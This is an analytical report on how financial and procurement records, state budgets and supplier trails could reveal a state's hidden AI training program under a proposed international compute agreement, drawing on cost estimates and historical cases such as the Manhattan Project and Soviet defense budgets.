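# Financial and procurement trails of a state-run covert AI program

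## Why look for money and purchases instead of buildings?

A covert AI program is a state-run effort to train a large AI model that the state hides from the other parties to an international agreement forbidding or limiting such training. Governments have not signed such an agreement yet. Researchers have drafted several, and every draft faces the worry that a state could accept the limits in public and keep training in secret. Most ideas for catching such a state begin with the physical site. AI data centers are big and hot and use a great deal of electricity, so satellite images and power records should reveal them. Financial intelligence, which is information about payments, accounts and ownership that investigators collect to find hidden activity, begins with the purchases instead. However well the state hides the site, suppliers sold it the chips, generators and concrete and were paid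 for them.

### What an agreement would forbid

One of the strictest drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that argues for halting work on superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text that limits how many calculations can be used to train a model. Training means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. The total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough gauge of how capable the model can be. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with a cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, must keep it in a monitored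 facility.

Other drafts are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four set numerical thresholds, and their outright bans begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold range matters for detection because the threshold determines how large a hidden program must be before it breaks the rules.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and analysts use it to add up chips of different kinds. Rahman (2026) puts 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 990 trillion each, in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* A common unit is useful for sites like Google's in Omaha, which runs on four types of Google's own chips. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory, estimates the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents, with 237 megawatts (MW)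 of power for the computing equipment and a capital cost of $9.0 billion.

At its full rated speed, a single H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, the proposed limit, and ten thousand of them would need a little over a day. Real training runs slower than that. Scher and colleagues assume half the rated speed when they estimate the cost of a run, which doubles both figures. Developers went well past the limit some time ago. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38 times the limit, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, and Rahman cites a 54-day stretch of that training on 16,384 H100s. A program near the frontier needs thousands of specialized, expensive chips, so the drafts treat chips as the thing to control.

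### What satellites and power records miss

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) picks out data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Ten megawatts corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The engineering also suggests that small sites are harder to identify, though, because data centers are recognizable from above mostly by their cooling equipment, and small ones can use the same kind as other buildings. The table takes its timings from Scher and colleagues and its descriptions of smaller sites from Koopmanschap and Barten, whose power figures are round numbers.

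| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Time to 10^24 FLOP at full rated speed | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 to 150 MW | under 3 hours | Transmission lines, substations, heat |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 1.2 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
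| 100 | about 0.1 MW | 117 days | A 12-meter container with ordinary condensers |

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, under active concealment, observers cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. The larger figure is half the capacity of Google Omaha. They think hiding a facility that large would be difficult, but they also list concealment among the things their paper studied least.

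Power records are also limited as a way to find covert data centers. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data center draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from earlier work by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW. A utility can detect a load of that size without knowing what it powers. If the state generates its own electricity off the grid, the utility has no record of the load, and any records it does have are held inside the country under suspicion. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to make sure none has become a data center, which could work where inspectors have a right to enter.

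The cameras cannot detect a site that is buried. Seismic sensors can pick up underground compressors and fans, but someone has to place the sensors nearby, so they are useful only after someone suspects the site.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the sea floor, drawing 150 MW or more. They think a state is less likely to hide a cluster there than underground or in a disguised industrial site on land, since large training runs need constant hands-on repair. Heat sensors would probably miss the cluster once it was running, except in shallow, calm water, but its construction would be easier to trace. Building the hulls requires the skills of a submarine yard, which 14 to 17 countries have, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable. An investigator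 could check a supplier list that short by hand.

### Splitting the site, keeping the bill

A state could spread its chips across many small sites instead of building one large one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers of 5,000 chips. Each would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and fall below the threshold above which Clymer's classifier caught everything.

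Splitting a training run across several sites used to be hard because the chips must keep exchanging updates to the model, which normally takes very fast links inside one building. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer between exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) reports that these methods often cut the exchanges by as much as a factor of 500, enough in principle for a run over ordinary internet connections. A split run would cost more, but Scher and Thiergart, using a 30% increase as an example, consider that well within the budget of a state determined to cheat.

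They conclude that verifiers should track chips from the factory onward rather than count on finding secret data centers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers other responses, including lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters and having internet providers watch data traffic, and finds drawbacks in both. Its last suggestion is to give the job to intelligence agencies. Even when nobody is cheating, public searches for data centers are incomplete. Epoch AI acknowledges, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some sites are too obscure for its methods to find and that the many centers under 100 MW could add up to significant computing power.

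A state can make its AI sites harder to see by satellite by splitting or burying them, but it still has to pay for them. Splitting also adds to the cost of a serious program, which already runs to billions of dollars. Rahman points out that a distributed run needs more hardware in total than a single cluster doing the same work, as well as more staff and premises. Rahman calls financial and procurement intelligence "very well-suited" to uncovering such operations and compares the problem to that of launderers who break a large sum into small transfers, which bank investigators have learned to spot.

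Purchases may not reveal a covert program so easily. An order for 5,000 chips looks like one that many companies might place. The state may also have bought its chips before the agreement existed, or acquired some of the many chips with no known owner, in which case the revealing payment would be in the past. Scher and colleagues would address this by collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. The hardest case for an investigator is a state that pays its own factories through its own banks, because no foreigner handles any part of the deal. Rahman's optimism is likewise limited to private buyers in market economies, and Rahman grants that no single intelligence tool is enough against a determined state.

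### A few lines in the verification literature

Arms-control treaties have long relied on national technical means, which are ways for one state to monitor another without its consent, such as satellites and signals interception. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START expressly allow these methods and forbid the parties to interfere with each other's monitoring. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) apply the term to AI and broaden it, listing remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

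In a short section on financial intelligence, Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and watch payments to known chip makers, and that governments compare the results with customs data. They cite as a precedent the suspicious activity report, which an American bank must file with its government when a transaction looks unlawful or unexplained. One such report in the early 2010s led to arrests in an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. A state could evade this monitoring by using shell corporations, or front companies, which buy or pay on behalf of a hidden party while appearing to act for themselves. Wasil and colleagues mention this in only one line of a table. They also concede that many AI purchases have legitimate uses and that bank secrecy and poor cooperation between countries would hinder monitoring.

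The bribery case is an imperfect precedent because banks file these reports with their own government. If that government is hiding the program, the most useful reports would go to the suspect. Reports from banks in other countries would still help, but only if the money passes through those banks.

Scher and Thiergart discuss the method in only a few lines. They write that covert projects might leave a "substantial money trail", and they rate the feasibility of looking for one as high, with less than a year needed to prepare. The only earlier work they cite on the method is the paper by Wasil and colleagues. The high rating should not be too reassuring. Financial investigators already exist and could start soon, but Scher and Thiergart don't estimate how often investigators would find a state program.

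Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and credit only these two with financial intelligence, while six include satellites. They list the method as a way to keep track of new chips but leave it out of their table of ways to find hidden facilities. That omission is odd if following the money is meant to help find such facilities. Later work also gives the method little attention. Scher's 2026 paper names a secret national project as the first threat to guard against and catalogs 28 ways of verifying limits on AI research, but it gives financial intelligence only half a sentence, as a way to notice chip rentals or hiring. Rahman grades six countermeasures for their strength against states, and financial intelligence is not among them.

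The count of two leaves out some proposals that use purchase records without calling them financial intelligence. Scher and colleagues want the sales files of chip makers and server companies, and they argue that even classified government programs will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. They rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for international verification at every size they consider, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. They rate satellites as only "somewhat useful" at 1,000 and don't count them as useful below that, and they stop counting power monitoring as useful below 10,000. These ratings are the judgment of people who favor an agreement, and nobody has tested them against a hidden program. They are still the clearest case in this literature that purchases might reveal a program too small to detect from its buildings.

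### Budgets, payments and procurement records

The money trail consists of traces that different people hold and that a state can tamper with to different degrees. An analyst searches budgets for a sum too large to hide or a heading that grows without explanation. But the state writes its own budget and can move spending off it, either by leaving the spending out or by entering it under another name.

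Payments leave records at banks. Some of those banks are abroad, because a bank that cannot settle a foreign-currency payment itself uses a correspondent bank to handle it. The correspondent bank sees the amount, the date and the two account holders. If one of them is a front company, the investigator still has to find its beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately controls it.

A procurement trail is the paperwork a purchase produces: the tender inviting bids, contract, invoice, customs entry and delivery note. The seller keeps copies, often in another country and out of the buyer's reach. These papers describe the goods, which a bank transfer seldom does. If a ministry secretly bought a large transformer from a foreign manufacturer, the budget might list the cost as regional development, and the bank would see a trading company paying an equipment maker. But the manufacturer's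 files would list the voltage, the delivery address and the name of the engineer who installed it.

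## What would a covert AI program have to pay for?

The records an investigator can look for depend on what the program buys and how much of it. Take two programs, one with 10,000 H100-equivalents drawing about 10 MW and one with 100,000 drawing about 150 MW. Two sums give their cost:

Capital cost = chips × price per installed chip + megawatts × construction cost per megawatt

Yearly cost = electricity + staff + maintenance

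The price of an installed chip includes its share of the server and network costs. The power figures differ more than tenfold because they assume different chips. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s draw 70 MW on their own and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network switches. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need 15 MW, but newer chips can do the same work with about 10 MW.

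### Chips, servers and networking

Nobody publishes a price for a large order of AI chips, and estimates differ by more than a factor of two. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a rough comparison from a newsletter on Chinese technology, prices an Nvidia server with eight H200 chips at about $450,000. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same speed, so that is about $56,000 per H100-equivalent. Networking adds only about $2,300 a chip by ChinaTalk's count, which gives each server eight $420 cables and 0.38 of a $40,000 switch.

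Newer hardware is much cheaper for the same computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt (GW) of server power. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 MW of server power, so each H100-equivalent would cost about $24,000 at that rate.

A state with its own chip industry might not pay much more. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Chinese-designed chips, costs about $8 million and has nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's $2.6 million rack of 72 newer chips. Huawei's system is therefore at least 50% more expensive per unit of computing power, at roughly $37,000 per H100-equivalent. The system also uses about twice as much electricity for the same work.

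A middle figure of $40,000 per installed chip gives $400 million for the smaller program and $4 billion for the larger.

### Building, power supply and cooling

*Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, lists costs for a conventional data center from $9.5 million per megawatt in Charlotte, North Carolina, to $15.2 million in Tokyo. The liquid cooling that dense AI hardware needs adds 7 to 10% in the United States. ChinaTalk uses $10 million per megawatt for the United States and $6 million for China, where labor is cheaper. At $10 million per megawatt, the smaller program's building costs $100 million and the larger one's $1.5 billion.

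Little of this money goes into the building itself. In Turner & Townsend's breakdown for liquid-cooled American sites, electrical work and equipment account for 48%, mechanical systems (largely cooling) for 33%, the contractor's overheads and fees for 10%, and the shell and architecture for 9%. For the larger program, that means about $720 million of electrical work, $495 million of mechanical work and $135 million for the structure visible in satellite images.

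Chips and construction together bring the capital cost to $500 million for the smaller program and $5.5 billion for the larger. Other defensible prices change these totals considerably. They fall to $300 million and $3.3 billion with the newest chips and Chinese building costs, and rise to $700 million and $8.1 billion with ChinaTalk's H200 server prices and Tokyo building costs. As a check on the larger figure, Epoch AI estimates a typical all-in cost of $44 million per megawatt of server power, or about $30 million per megawatt when the power for cooling and other loads is included. At 150 MW, those rates give a total between $4.5 billion and $6.6 billion.

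### Electricity, staff and maintenance

If the larger program ran at full power all year, it would use 150 MW × 8,760 hours = 1,314,000 megawatt-hours, or 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh). At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price used in Epoch AI's model of American data center running costs, that electricity would cost $110 million. The smaller program would use 0.09 TWh and pay about $7 million. Both figures are on the high side, since real sites typically average 60 to 80% of capacity. Electricity is one of the smaller expenses, even though it is what a power monitor would most want to detect. ChinaTalk calls electricity and water "essentially rounding errors" beside hardware and construction.

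Staff costs are harder to estimate. Microsoft's 400 MW Fairwater site in Wisconsin will employ about 500 people, which ChinaTalk considers the upper end. An American data center operator earns a little over $120,000 a year. On that basis, 50 site workers for the smaller program would cost $6 million a year, and 200 for the larger would cost $24 million. The researchers and engineers who design the model cost more. The table includes 100 of them for the smaller program and 500 for the larger, at $300,000 each, which is a guess and probably low by company standards. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 to research staff.

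Maintenance is mostly replacing parts. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The table's figure for annual upkeep, 2% of the capital cost, is also an assumption.

| Item | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network, at $40,000 a chip | $400 million | $4,000 million |
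| Building, power supply and cooling, at $10 million per MW | $100 million | $1,500 million |
| **Capital cost** | **$500 million** | **$5,500 million** |
| Electricity, at 8.34 cents per kWh | $7 million | $110 million |
| Staff | $36 million | $174 million |
| Maintenance | $10 million | $110 million |
| **Yearly cost** | **$53 million** | **$394 million** |
| **Three years, all in** | **$0.7 billion** | **$6.7 billion** |

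### Experiments and data

The table has no line for experiments because a state that owns its chips runs them on hardware it has already bought, but they still take up most of the chips' time. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the runs that produced their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, roughly 10% of it on final runs. Final runs accounted for 23% of the $141 million spent by MiniMax and 12% of the $216 million spent by Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest of the three companies' spending went on trial runs, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is training material written by other models.

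The advertised price of a training run is a poor guide to the cost of a program. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. But *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an outside estimate that DeepSeek and its parent fund had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

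By the same arithmetic, the strictest draft limit would be hard to enforce by tracking money alone. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 850,000 chip-hours at a third of the rated speed, which is near the top of the range they assume for ordinary training. That run costs between $1.3 million and $2.6 million, and budget analysts and banks are unlikely to notice a single payment of that size. A state has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars only if it wants a sustained program with room for failed ideas.

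At the same speed, the larger program could perform about 10^27 operations a year. If 10 to 23% of them went into one final training run, that run would be roughly three to six times as large as the one that trained Llama 3.1. The smaller program's final run would be a tenth as large, which is still at least ten times the strictest proposed limit.

A program that follows others can save on experiments because others have already shown what works. It can also train on the answers of a rival's model (distillation). Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from the model. How much followers save is unclear from the three companies Denain and Wu cover, because Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The totals above exclude licensed data and data that people write to order, which would cost extra.

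### Could either program compete in late 2026?

The smaller one could not. A rich private company can afford something like it. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, for example, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, though the A100 is only about a third as fast as the H100.

The larger program would have matched the world's leading data centers in mid-2024, when they had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2, in Memphis, now has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW of server power, worth about $42 billion at Epoch AI's typical prices. Companies also use many sites at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's total capacity at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later, so the larger program would be comparable to the OpenAI of 2023. Anthropic spent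 $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That would have been enough to build the larger program.

The gap is narrower for a single model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the most expensive training run to date, which had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026. The larger program's chips would rent for about $1.75 billion a year at $2 an hour, so a few months of the whole cluster would cost as much as such a run. The state would get less computing for the money if its chips were older, and the run would leave less time for experiments. The state could probably produce a respectable model some way behind the leaders, but it would struggle to be the first to find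 out what works.

Improvements in algorithms also let a state do more with the same chips. CSIS cites an estimate that they cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents in late 2026 could do what more than a million could have done in mid-2024, if the state's engineers know the newer algorithms, some of which companies keep secret.

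Under a working agreement, though, the state would not need to match Colossus 2, because its rivals would be training under the limit. A program of either size would still be far above the stricter limits. The frontier figures are more useful for judging how easily a covert program could hide its purchases. A $5.5 billion project is modest while companies spend tens of billions on single sites. If an agreement stopped that building, there would be far fewer large purchases to hide it among.

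### What concealment adds

The cheapest disguise is an ordinary industrial building. Teague and colleagues point out that equipment can arrive there in normal shipments and that staff can come and go without attracting attention. A state that already had its chips might pay almost nothing extra for this kind of secrecy.

More thorough concealment costs more, but published estimates of how much are scarce. This example assumes that smugglers charge 50% more per installed chip, which would raise the cost of the larger program's hardware from $4 billion to $6 billion. For comparison, the American government takes a 25% cut of legal H200 sales to China.

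Doubling the cost of construction, from $1.5 billion to $3 billion, is a generous allowance for burial. The electrical and cooling equipment costs much the same underground, so nearly all the increase would have to come from the structure. Its cost would have to rise from $135 million for a surface shell to $1.6 billion for an excavation.

If splitting the program among many sites adds 30%, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, the increase applies to both hardware and construction. The larger program would then cost ($6 billion + $3 billion) × 1.3 = $11.7 billion, and the smaller one about $1 billion. Concealment would therefore roughly double the capital cost, a heavy expense but hardly a prohibitive one for a state that considers the program vital.

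Delays would cost the state money without leaving an invoice or a transfer, because the loss would not be paid to anyone. The large American sites that Epoch AI follows have taken, or are expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. A secret project with fewer contractors and irregular deliveries would presumably be slower for its size. Epoch AI's cost model spreads the price of servers over their working life, with interest, at 24% of the purchase price a year. At that rate, the state would lose about $960 million of the value of the larger program's chips if they sat in a warehouse for a year while the tunnels were unfinished.

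The other measures do leave a trail of payments. A smuggling premium goes to middlemen, who are often abroad. If there are twenty sites, each needs its own power connection. Each method of hiding from satellites has its own suppliers, and how much an investigator can learn from those suppliers depends on where they are.

### Who handles the money?

Some of the money goes abroad, where other governments can compel the sellers and banks that handle it to hand over their records. Some goes to private firms at home, such as builders and electrical contractors. These firms keep invoices, pay taxes and talk to their suppliers, but they answer to the state that is hiding the program. The rest stays within the state. A ministry pays a state utility, an army construction unit or a government laboratory, and only officials see the transfer.

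Three years of spending on the larger program, excluding any concealment premium, could be divided very differently among foreign suppliers, private domestic firms and the state. In one case, the state imports its chips, half its electrical and cooling equipment and its spare parts. Private domestic firms do the rest of the construction, and the state supplies the power and employs the staff. In another, a state-owned company makes the chips using foreign parts worth 10% of their price, private domestic firms receive half the construction budget, and state bodies do everything else. These shares are illustrative, but the dependence on foreign parts is realistic. When ChinaTalk made its estimates, Huawei had not yet built a CloudMatrix 384 entirely from Chinese components and was drawing on a shrinking stockpile of foreign memory chips.

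| Where the $6.7 billion goes | State that imports its chips | State that makes its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Across a border | $4.9 billion | $0.4 billion |
| To private firms at home | $0.9 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Stays inside the state | $0.9 billion | $5.5 billion |

The total is the same, but the part that foreigners can see falls by more than nine-tenths. An investigator who knew only that a covert program costs $6.7 billion would have little idea whether to expect thousands of foreign invoices or a few dozen. The total matters mainly to someone reading the state's accounts, and anyone working from bank and supplier records should care more about how much of the money passes through businesses outside the state's control.

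A state that imports can also reduce its exposure by using chips already in the country. Epoch AI estimates that customers worldwide had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, so the larger program needs only 0.7% of them. If the government requisitioned the chips from its own companies, the spending that crosses the border in the first case would drop from $4.9 billion to about $0.9 billion. Most of that would go on switchgear, transformers and cooling machinery, which an investigator watching only chip sales would miss.

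A program's size is therefore a poor guide to how visible it is. On the same assumptions, the smaller program in a state that imports everything sends nearly $0.5 billion abroad over three years. The larger program in the state that makes its own chips sends less money abroad, even though it has ten times the computing power.

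## Could the spending be seen in a state's budget?

If a state makes its own chips, it spends most of the larger program's $6.7 billion domestically, so an investigator would have to look for the spending in the state's accounts. Over three years, the full sum averages about $2.2 billion a year.

### How analysts look for hidden spending

The simplest method is to read the published budget line by line. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* is an interview with Catie Edmondson, who reads American spending bills this way as a Congress reporter for the New York Times. She looks for programs that sound odd, then asks members of the committee that wrote the bill what the vague phrases mean. She calls it "not a science" and worries about what she has missed. Footnotes and annexes are also worth reading closely, because they can show money moving between ministries or new capital for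 state-owned companies.

Another method is to take a published total, subtract everything with a known purpose and ask what the remainder paid for. A state can record military spending under a civilian heading, so Western analysts of the Soviet Union also searched the rest of the budget for items to add to the official defense figure. Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, pointed in *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) to a rise of almost 11% in the Soviet science budget, which probably covered most research for both space and defense. An analyst can try the same subtraction on a whole economy, given good estimates of its output and who uses that output. CIA economists built national accounts for the Soviet Union, with figures for urban wages, household consumption and investment.

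Analysts who distrust the published budget can estimate spending from the bottom up. They count the soldiers, ships, missiles and buildings they can observe, multiply each count by a unit price and add up the results. Satellite images help with the counting but don't show prices. The method is also poorly suited to finding a covert program, because analysts must find a facility such as a data center before they can estimate its cost.

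Errors build up in any such sum. Suppose an analyst estimates ten items at $10 billion each, and each estimate could be off by 10%, or $1 billion. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is √10 × $1 billion, or about $3.2 billion. If one mistaken assumption about prices affects all ten estimates, the error is the full $10 billion. The larger program's $2.2 billion a year is smaller than either error.

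### How the Manhattan Project was paid for

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a well-documented case of a government hiding a huge expense from its legislature. Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, wrote to President Roosevelt at the end of 1942 that the work would cost about $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes Bush's warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The final cost was around $2 billion, five times the estimate.

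At first, officials spent money that Congress had voted for other purposes, including funds for the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they needed more than they could divert, and congressional leaders agreed to put $800 million into a military spending bill under the phrase "expediting production". In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves, the general in charge, wrote that all the money came from two headings, "Engineer Service Army" and "Expediting Production of Equipment and Supplies". The project had spent $1,493 million by the end of March 1945, including $1,148 million on construction. Roosevelt had approved telling seven members of Congress the project's general purpose.

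Edmondson found nobody in the floor debates on the 1944 bill who questioned the line. Speeding up production sounded like an ordinary wartime expense. The sum was also small relative to the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the project at 1% of federal spending in its peak year.

Some people did notice, as Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Members of Congress had heard a good deal about the project from their constituents. It employed 120,000 people and had trouble recruiting them, and there were rumors of waste and expensive housing. A Senate committee on wartime waste, led by Harry Truman, decided to visit the plant near Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan,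 was more persistent. He sat on the subcommittee for military appropriations, which had heard about the project in general terms in secret sessions, and he threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more.

Edmondson says Engel paid for his own trips to military sites and realized something was happening at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, because the army would not let him in. Engel had not found a suspicious total in the budget. Much of his argument with Patterson was about land, housing and roads. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of those costs, expecting it to satisfy him for a while.

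Someone like Engel would find much less evidence of a covert AI program. The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and the larger AI program would cost less than a third as much. The difference in staff would be much greater. The AI program would employ about 700 people once it was running, fewer than one for every 170 Manhattan Project workers on Patterson's count. It would need construction crews for a time, but no new towns. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorized disclosures during the Manhattan Project. A program with so few staff would presumably leak less often, though each person might know more.

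### What America publishes about its intelligence budget

The journalist Tim Weiner considers the 1944 line the first American "black budget", a sum that Congress approves without most members knowing its purpose. The practice spread during the Cold War. The National Intelligence Program funds the CIA and other national spy agencies, including some inside the Defense Department. The United States now publishes the program's total budget but almost nothing about its parts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the fiscal year 2025 total as $73.3 billion in *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) and ruled out releasing any other classified details.

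An outsider can learn little from a single budget total. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports a request of $81.9 billion for 2026, $8.5 billion more than for 2025. That increase alone would pay for the larger AI program for three years. The request for 2027 was again $81.9 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). An unchanged total is no more reassuring than a rising one, because a new program can replace an old one.

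In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked a 178-page summary of that year's US intelligence budget, which let outsiders check their estimates. The total of $52.6 billion was already public, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Edward Snowden leaks again* explains, but the division among agencies was secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had $10.8 billion, close to an earlier press estimate of about $10 billion cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post*. The CIA had $14.7 billion, a budget that "vastly exceeds outside estimates", according to the reporters Barton Gellman and Greg Miller, quoted in *Rare Glimpse into the National Intelligence Program's 'Black Budget'*.

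The summary also listed about $2.6 billion for covert action, roughly what the larger AI program would cost in a year. No one could have worked out that figure from the $52.6 billion total. It became public only through a leak, even though the United States publishes far more about its spending than most states that might run a covert program.

### Pricing the Soviet armed forces

The CIA did not trust the Soviet defense budget, so it made its own estimate. Its analysts counted troops and weapons, estimated what many of them would cost in the United States, and converted the dollars into rubles using the few Soviet prices they knew. Helms estimated that the Soviet Union would spend at least 21 to 23 billion rubles in 1968 on the military, the nuclear program and space. That was equivalent to about $60 billion and considerably more than the announced budget.

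In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimates of Soviet military spending in rubles, mainly because of new evidence about prices. Soviet factories were less efficient than the analysts had assumed, so each weapon cost many more rubles. The CIA's count of weapons hardly changed, but the military's estimated share of Soviet output rose from 6–8% to 11–13%.

The CIA's later *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* puts Soviet defense spending in 1967 at 35 to 40 billion rubles. Helms's estimate for 1968 was little more than half that, although the two figures differ somewhat in what they cover. Helms's numbers imply that a ruble bought about $2.70 worth of military goods. If the same $60 billion of goods cost 37.5 billion rubles, the midpoint of the later range, a ruble bought only $1.60 worth.

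The revision raised the CIA's estimates for some parts of Soviet defense spending more than its estimate of the total. In 1974 William Colby, then the CIA's director, told a congressional subcommittee that weapons purchases and military construction had fallen to about 20% of Soviet defense spending by 1972. After the revision, the CIA put them at about 40%. Because the estimated total had also doubled, the estimate for weapons and construction was about four times as high as before. A covert data center would belong in this category, along with factories and missile silos.

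Trends were also hard to see at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* describes a 1986 report in which the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency agreed that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed in 1974, not in 1976 as they had previously believed. If specialists were still correcting the date of a change in the whole Soviet military budget twelve years later, they would have little hope of spotting an AI program in a state's budget while it was being built.

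### Why estimates of Chinese spending disagree

*Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (Beaver, 2024) argues that analysts are now having the same debate about China that they had about the Soviet Union, and that the United States needs to train economists to make these estimates again. China announced a defense budget of 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.7 billion) in March 2026, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*. Hardly any outside analysts think that figure covers all of China's military spending. For 2024, when the official figure was about $232 billion, estimates ranged from almost the same amount to three times as much.

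| Source of the estimate | China's military spending, around 2024 |
|---|---|
| Official budget | $232 billion |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies | $235 billion |
| Pentagon, December 2025 report | $306 to $378 billion |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | $318 billion |
| Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham | $471 billion |
| Figure mentioned in the US Senate | $700 billion |

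The Pentagon's range in the table comes from Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026), which reports that actual spending was probably 32 to 63% above the announced figure. The institutes' estimates and the Senate figure come from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

Off-budget spending is one cause of the disagreement. The Lowy Institute lists research and development, weapons bought abroad and military pensions among the items missing from the official figure. Analysts have to decide which of these count as military and then estimate each one. CSIS points out that there is no universal standard for what to include. Countries' reporting of their spending to the United Nations is also voluntary.

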